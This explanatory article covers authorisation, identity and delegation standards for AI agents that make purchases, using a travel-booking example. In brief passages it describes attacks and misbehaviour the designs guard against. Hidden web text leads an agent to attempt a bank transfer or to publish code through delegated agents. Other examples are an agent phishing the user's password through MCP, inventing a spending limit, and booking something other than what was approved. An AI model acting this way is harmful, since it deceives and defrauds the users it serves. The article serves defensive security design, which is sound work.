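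They distinguish between limits on tasks, such as "draft a financial report", and limits on resources, such as which folders, websites or accounts the agent can reach. They would enforce the resource limits first, because software can list resources and check each request against the list, whereas nobody can list every step that booking a sensible flight might involve. A resource list is also easy to log and audit, and existing access-control systems can enforce it.

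Most importantly, resource limits still hold when the language model fails. If hidden text on a website causes Nora's agent to try to transfer her savings, it cannot do so because it has no access to her bank account. Read-only access would have stopped Emily's agent from archiving and deleting emails when she had asked only for suggestions.

But lists of resource limits can become very long, and each new service may need its own. An agent can also do the wrong thing while staying within its limits. A cap of €400 limits what Nora can lose on the ticket, but it doesn't stop the agent from booking a flight that lands the day after the wedding. South and colleagues would therefore keep her instructions as guidance for the agent and use the resource limits as a safety net.

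The translation can also go wrong. If the model turns "don't spend a fortune" into a limit of €4,000, that limit stands unless Nora notices it. An attacker might trick the model into writing broader rules than she intended. Rules also go out of date, for example when someone adds salary records to a folder the agent is already allowed to read. South and colleagues cite earlier systems that turn plain language into access rules, but they leave testing the reliability of translation in their own scheme to future work.

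No list covers everything, so the agent will sometimes have to ask Nora. South and colleagues suggest fixed rules for routine actions and questions for rare or sensitive ones, though they admit it is hard to decide which actions need a question. If the agent asks too often, Nora may start to approve requests without reading them, a problem the researchers call prompt fatigue.

In the walking-tour example of the off-switch game, waiting for Nora is worth €8 if she is careful. If she approves everything, waiting is worth only €2, the same as acting without her, but the log still records that a human approved every step.

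NIST compares this to attacks in which someone who has stolen a password keeps sending the owner login requests until the owner approves one. As one remedy, AI companies are working on having the user approve a plan for the whole task at the start, so that the agent has fewer reasons to interrupt her. But she then has more to read at once, and the plan may not cover what the agent later encounters.

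### Verifiable credentials and the central provider

OpenID Connect usually depends on a central provider to issue and validate tokens. If Nora's agent uses the same provider to deal with an airline, a clinic and a bank, that provider can see that she is a customer of all three and when the agent contacts them. The provider could give her a different identifier for each service, which would make it harder for the airline and the clinic to match their records, but it would still see all the logins.

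Verifiable credentials, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), reduce this dependence. An issuer, such as a government or a bank, signs a set of claims about a person or an agent. The holder keeps the credential and presents it to whoever needs it. The recipient checks the signature, so the issuer doesn't have to take part each time.

The holder can also reveal only some of the claims. A company that sells wine tastings needs to know that Nora is an adult and that her agent may spend €30, but it doesn't need her date of birth. For the flight, she would gain less privacy because the airline needs her name anyway.

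| | OpenID Connect | Verifiable credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part in a check | Usually the provider as well as the relying party | The relying party can often check alone |
| What the provider or issuer can see | Which services the agent uses, and when | Possibly nothing after it issues the credential |
| What the relying party learns | The information in the tokens | Only the claims that the holder chooses to show |
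| Existing support | Well-tested software for renewing, revoking and restricting tokens | Needs more work to do the same on a large scale |

Revocation could reduce this privacy. If the airline checks with the issuer before every sale that a credential is still valid, the issuer again learns where Nora is shopping. Without this check, the airline may accept a credential she has withdrawn.

South and colleagues think combining OpenID Connect with verifiable credentials is the most practical option. The agent's ID token could contain a verifiable credential with details about the agent, and services that already use OpenID Connect could accept the token as usual. South and colleagues acknowledge that the full OpenID Connect process may involve more steps than necessary, since the user might have to authorise the agent separately with each service. They favour it mainly because so many websites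 already support it.

### What was in force by late 2026

By late 2026, the foundations of such a system were established standards, but most of the work specific to AI agents was still in draft or in planning:

| Document or technology | Status |
|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 | IETF standard since 2012 |
| OpenID Connect | OpenID Foundation specification since 2014 |
| W3C verifiable credentials, version 1.1 | W3C recommendation since 2022 |
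| OAuth 2.1 | Draft as of February 2026 |
| Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) and Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant | Emerging standards as of August 2026 |
| Authorization in the Model Context Protocol | In use, and based on the OAuth 2.1 draft |
| NIST guidelines on protecting tokens | Final since September 2026 |
| NIST design principles for agent identity | Blog post, October 2026 |
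| NIST practice guide on agent identity | Not yet published |
| Delegation token of South and colleagues | Research proposal |

Newer IETF work addresses parts of this problem. WIMSE covers how programs identify themselves to each other across different systems. The Identity Assertion grant would let a company's login service help one application get access to another on a user's behalf. Another extension, Rich Authorization Requests, allows more detailed permissions than the broad categories in ordinary access tokens. It could express a limit such as Nora's €400, though the airline and the agent would still have to agree on how to write it.

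The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common way to connect AI models to outside tools and data. In January 2025, South and colleagues found it useful but too limited for delegation, because it offered communication and optional access controls but no broader identity management. In 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues reported in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* that MCP had adopted OAuth as its main method of authorising agents.

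This covers permission to use a tool. An airline doesn't necessarily learn from it that a request comes from an AI agent, or that Nora set a limit of €400. MCP also lets an agent ask its user for more information during a task. NIST points out that an agent could use this feature to ask for the user's password and then impersonate the user. The protocol warns against using the feature to request sensitive information.

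The OpenID Foundation published the whitepaper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* in 2025. According to The Paypers' *OpenID Foundation warns of security flaws in AI agent identity*, the whitepaper recommends that organisations use established protocols such as OAuth 2.0, connect agents through standard interfaces such as MCP, and manage agents as identities in their own right. The foundation warned that without common standards, agents may be unable to work securely across different systems. The whitepaper's advice doesn't oblige anyone to accept a particular kind of token.

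NIST's draft proposal for a demonstration project, by Booth and colleagues, starts with the easier case of agents inside companies, which can control both the agents and the systems they use. It sets aside external agents from untrusted sources, and an airline might see Nora's agent as one of these. NIST also asked how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action and how to handle agents that act on someone's behalf, so it considered these questions open a year after South and colleagues had proposed an answer.

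The paper drew more than 600 responses, and NIST later decided to cover consumer uses as well. In October 2026, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) presented ten principles for both settings. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should leave records it can't alter. Its permissions should also stay separate from its decisions about what to try, as in South and colleagues' resource limits.

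NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet meet all ten principles. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference session on 10 November 2026, still called the demonstration project "planned". The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops ways to log in without passwords, is looking at credentials that would tie an agent to the identity of its user, for consumers like Nora. NIST says this work is in its early phases.

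## Checking authority for each transaction and along chains of agents

A delegation token records what Nora authorised when she signed it, but whether her agent may make a particular purchase also depends on what has happened since. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, gives three reasons why a valid credential may not be enough: another agent may already have spent the money, an earlier attempt at the same purchase may have gone through, or the principal may have withdrawn her permission.

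The token for Nora's flight avoided the first problem by naming a single airline, which could keep its own count. But most trips involve several sellers. Suppose Nora runs a small company, and her agent may spend up to €500 per purchase and €600 in total on a business trip to Lisbon. The agent finds a flight and a hotel for €400 each and asks to buy both at the same moment. Each purchase is within both limits, but together they cost €800, which exceeds the limit for the trip.

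### From request to receipt

Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, describe the Authority Protocol, a design by the company ChainIT for checking each payment before money moves. They point out that human employees cause the same problems, for example when two people release payments at once against the same balance, or when someone changes the bank account on an invoice after a manager has approved it.

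The protocol starts from a record of who in an organisation may do what, within which limits and with whose approval. Nora's grant to her agent is a separate entry that refers to this record. If she changes the grant, the system adds a new entry and keeps the old one, so an auditor can see what the agent was allowed to do on any date. The entry proves only that Nora gave the authority, so each time the agent tries to use that authority, the system checks whether it is still valid.

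The agent has no direct access to the company's bank account and can only propose payments. If it proposes the €400 flight, the purchase goes through these steps:

1. The agent writes out the transaction in a standard form, including the payee, the account that will receive the money, the amount and the fees. The system computes a hash of it. The form fixes details such as decimals, because "400" and "400.00" would otherwise have different hashes.
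2. A rules engine compares the transaction with the agent's identity, its grant and the company's rules.
3. The system checks that its evidence is recent enough, for example that the grant is still in force and that the airline is not on a sanctions list.
4. It reserves €400 of the agent's remaining budget.
5. If the purchase goes beyond the grant, perhaps because the seller is new, a person with the necessary authority has to approve this exact transaction. The system then repeats its checks.
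6. It issues a single-use credential for this transaction, which expires within seconds or minutes.
7. The payment adapter, the software that connects to the bank or card network, recomputes the hash from the instruction it is about to send. If the hashes match, it uses up the credential and sends the payment.
8. The system records the outcome and seals the record. A later refund gets its own record, linked to the first.

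Step 7 guards against a common fraud in which someone replaces the seller's bank account after Nora has approved a payment. The replacement changes the hash, so her approval no longer applies. European payment rules already require an authentication code tied to the amount and the payee, and the protocol extends this to every detail that matters.

In step 3, the system can rely on a saved status report, which says whether anyone has withdrawn the grant, as long as

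time since the report ≤ min(limit for this level of risk, limit in the company's policy)

Suppose these limits are 30 and 15 minutes and the report dates from 10:00. The system can still use the report at 10:12, but at 10:20 it has to request a new one. If Nora withdraws the grant at 10:05, a purchase at 10:12 will still go through. Blackburn and colleagues accept this risk for routine payments and require a live check for riskier ones, such as a payment to a new payee.

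### Two purchases at once

Step 4 keeps the agent from buying both the flight and the hotel, but only if the system checks the budget and reserves the money in one indivisible step. Otherwise the two requests can overlap:

| Order of events | Check first, reserve later | Check and reserve in one step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flight: €600 left, passes | Flight: €600 left, passes and reserves €400 |
| 2 | Hotel: €600 left, passes | Hotel: €200 left, refused |
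| 3 | Flight: reserves €400 | |
| 4 | Hotel: reserves €400 | |
| Total committed | €800 | €400 |

Blackburn and colleagues give a similar example, in which two payments of $4,000 arrive when $5,000 is left. After the refusal, Nora's agent can look for a hotel for €200 or ask her to approve the €400 one. Her approval would cover only that purchase and leave the agent's limits unchanged.

Zhou and Zhang note that indivisible reservations are well established in computing, but that agents make failures harder to handle. Suppose the airline doesn't reply to the €400 purchase request. An ordinary program would resend the request with the same identifier, so the airline could recognise the duplicate. An agent may instead try another airline, which has never seen that identifier. If the system has released the €400 by then, Nora could end up with two flights. If the system keeps the money reserved,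 the agent has only €200 for a hotel until someone finds out what happened.

Blackburn and colleagues require the adapter to check what happened to the first request before it submits anything new. But some services can't report this, which Zhou and Zhang list as an open problem. Withdrawing the agent's permission would stop further attempts but wouldn't cancel a request the airline already has.

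Little evidence supports the Authority Protocol so far. *Provable Authority* is a white paper by five ChainIT executives and contains no security proof, test or measurement. The protocol also needs adapters because not all existing payment networks accept its credentials. The argument for reserving money in one step holds regardless of the company's claims, but the reservation protects Nora's limit only if every purchase draws on the same ledger. An agent that finds a company card saved in a browser can spend outside that ledger.

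### What payment schemes prove to a merchant

An airline can't see the ledger in Nora's company, so it needs evidence of its own. Google designed its Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, because payment systems assume that a person is clicking "buy" on a trusted website. It replaces the click with mandates, which are signed digital statements of what the user has authorised. There are two kinds, and each can be open or closed:

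| | Open | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout mandate, for the merchant | Limits on what the agent may buy and where | One finished order |
| Payment mandate, for the payment | Limits such as a budget, permitted payees and dates | One payment |

Nora can sign open mandates in advance and let the agent buy the ticket while she is away. According to a summary by the vendor Eco, these mandates must include the agent's public key and should expire as soon as the task allows. When the agent finds a flight, it signs the closed mandates itself.

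The AP2 specification also requires the merchant's signature. Suppose the airline offers the direct flight for €350. It signs this offer, and the agent's closed checkout mandate includes a hash of the signed offer. The airline checks the mandate and must return a receipt whether it accepts or rejects the mandate. If the airline raised the price to €380, the hash would no longer match, even though the new price is within Nora's limit of €500 per purchase.

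In a dispute, the airline can therefore show that the agent had authority to place this order, and Nora can show what the airline offered. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a specification for online checkout, can carry these mandates. It requires the checkout mandate to contain the merchant's signature, so the second signature covers the first. But it uses AP2 mandates only where both the business and the platform support them.

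A mandate can state a budget of €600, but its signature doesn't show how much the agent has already spent, so someone still has to keep a running total. Blackburn and colleagues cite work by Lan and colleagues that adds single-use checks to AP2 to stop simultaneous requests from reusing an authorisation.

Blackburn and colleagues describe two other schemes from late 2025: Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which authenticates agents to merchants, and OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol, a standard for checkout by agents. The first lets the airline identify the agent, and the second gives the agent and the airline a common way to complete an order. Neither by itself proves that Nora authorised the purchase; AP2's checkout mandate is meant to do that.

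### Passing authority to another agent

Nora's agent might hire a second agent that specialises in hotels. It should be able to pass on some of its own authority but never more than it has, a rule that researchers call attenuation. The two grants might look like this:

| | Nora's agent | Hotel agent |
|---|---|---|
| Total budget | €600 | €250 |
| Purpose | Flights and hotels for the Lisbon trip | One hotel in Lisbon |
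| Valid until | 8 May | 8 May |
| May hire another agent | Yes | No |

Each line of the second grant has to be at least as narrow as the same line of the first. If the hotel agent's grant ran until 10 May, it would break the rule despite the smaller budget, because the hotel agent could spend money on 9 May, when Nora's agent no longer could.

Zhou and Zhang describe systems that use cryptography to enforce this. Some use tokens called macaroons. A holder can add restrictions to a macaroon, but nobody can remove them. In some of these systems, a language model chooses the restrictions, and the cryptography can't ensure that it chooses well.

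Restrictions can also disappear when one system translates them for another. Suppose the hotel agent's grant becomes a credential that says only "may pay up to €250". A €240 hotel in Porto would then pass the check, although Nora's agent authorised only a hotel in Lisbon. Zhou and Zhang state the condition that this breaks, which in simplified form is

effects that the credentials and checks allow ⊆ effects that the policy allows

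The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. A system meets this condition even if it blocks some permitted purchases, but not if it allows a single forbidden one.

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, store delegations as links in a graph, which the system checks at every request. In their model, an agent may use a resource only if

- a chain of valid delegations leads to it from a person who may use the resource herself;
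- the agent has an active session in a scope, such as a project, that covers the resource.

Suppose Nora is allowed to open her company's travel folder. She delegates this access to her agent for one hour, and her agent delegates it to the hotel agent. When the hour ends, her delegation expires and both agents lose access at the next check. The same happens if Nora loses her own access, unless someone else with access has also delegated to them.

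Ibrahim and Li prove that whenever the system grants an agent access, such a person, chain and session exist. They also prove that adding agents to an existing system doesn't change what people may do in it.

Like the resource limits of South and colleagues, these checks still hold if hidden text in a document misleads the agent reading it. They protect less if the text misleads an agent that coordinates others. If the text contains an instruction to publish a project's code, the coordinating agent could delegate the job to a coding agent, and the chain back to the human would be valid.

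The theorem also guarantees only that some person behind the agent has permission, not that the agent is currently serving that person. Suppose Omar has also delegated to the hotel agent, and he, but not Nora, may open a folder of hotel contracts. If the agent has a session in the right scope, its request to open the folder will pass the check even while it is working on Nora's trip. A company could avoid this by giving the agent a separate identity for each person it serves.

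The second gap is that the theorem doesn't show attenuation, meaning that each link in a chain is narrower than the one before. To check this, a system needs a definition of "narrower", which Ibrahim and Li leave to each application. Budgets and dates are easy to compare, but it is less clear whether "business travel" is narrower than "expenses for the Lisbon project".

Tests of the model used artificial data that resembled Google Drive and Slack, with up to about 786,000 relationships. In every test, the median check took less than 7 milliseconds. In the largest test, adding agents made the median check 30% slower but more than doubled the average time, so some checks must have been much slower than the rest. These times are short enough for a system to check every request, although real companies may have more complicated structures.

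Attenuation alone doesn't protect a total budget. If Nora's agent keeps its €600 limit after giving the hotel agent €250, the two can spend €850 without either exceeding its own grant. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent that may buy one item but asks two others to buy one each. Nora's agent could instead subtract the €250 from its limit, leaving €350. But then it couldn't buy a €380 flight, even if the hotel cost €210 and the total was only €590. With a shared ledger, both purchases could go through, and the hotel agent would still have its €250 cap.

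### Proving authority without revealing it

The agent could show the hotel that it may pay €210 by revealing its limit of €250, but the hotel might then ask for €250, as the opponent did in Liu's negotiation benchmark. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this because it lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement would be that the price is within the agent's limit.

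Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, propose such proofs for individual requests. The agent sends the proof to a gateway, a program that guards the resource. The information is divided as follows:

| The gateway sees | The agent can keep secret |
|---|---|
| The agent's public identifier | The secret key behind it |
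| A hash of the request | The details of the request |
| A hash of the circumstances | The circumstances themselves |
| Which version of which policy applies | Private facts that the policy depends on, such as a limit |
| A number for single use, and the time | |

The proof shows that four conditions hold together:

R = BindPrincipal ∧ BindRequest ∧ BindContext ∧ SatisfyPolicy

The symbol ∧ means "and". The "principal" in the first condition is the agent itself, which must know the secret key behind its identifier. The request and the circumstances must match their hashes, and together with the private facts they must satisfy the policy. Without the second condition, someone could attach a proof for a €210 hotel to a request for a €2,100 one. The gateway also keeps a list of the single-use numbers so nobody can use the same proof twice.

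None of the four conditions requires the principal to confirm the private facts. Unless the policy checks for her signature on the limit, an agent could invent a limit of €10,000 and prove that its purchase is below it.

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández built a prototype and measured it over 20 runs on a desktop computer:

| Step | Average |
|---|---|
| Preparing the secret inputs | 62 ms |
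| Creating the proof | 352 ms |
| Checking the proof | 309 ms |
| Size of the proof | 805 bytes |

The three steps take about 0.72 seconds, including the time to start the software for each one. That hardly matters for one hotel booking, but an agent that needed a new proof for each of 200 actions would spend almost two and a half minutes proving them. It could instead prove once that its whole plan is permitted, but then somebody has to check that it follows the plan.

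The prototype is a proof of concept. It ties each proof to an agent and a plan, but not to the circumstances, and checks a fixed policy. It hasn't been tested with chains of agents. No outside expert has audited the cryptographic circuit, and the security arguments are only sketches. The software also needs a trusted setup, so users have to trust whoever generated its initial parameters.

A more basic limitation is that the proof covers the request the agent submitted, which may differ from what the agent then does. The agent could get approval for a €210 room and then book a €400 one. The Authority Protocol is designed to prevent this for payments by having the adapter compare the approved transaction with the actual payment instruction. For other actions, Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández suggest adding trusted hardware or verifiable records of what the software did.

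### Permitted purchases that the principal doesn't want

Like the delegation token, these checks can't show that Nora wants what her agent buys. If she is in a hurry, the €200 connecting flight passes all of them but is still the wrong choice for her.

Asking her to approve the purchase helps only if she understands what she is approving. Blackburn and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol doesn't protect an authorised person who has been misled about a payment. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández add that a proof doesn't establish the agent's intent. A valid proof can also confirm a wrong decision if the policy in the software doesn't match what the organisation meant.

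Zhou and Zhang suggest that an agent should compare several adequate plans and consider how much access each needs. This would favour an agent that compares hotels itself over one that sends Nora's personal details to an outside service. This comparison doesn't help with the flights, because both require the same permissions.

Nora could prevent the mistake by authorising only the €350 direct flight, but then she would have chosen the flight herself and the agent would only be paying for it. Any authorisation that leaves the agent a real choice also lets it choose something she doesn't want.
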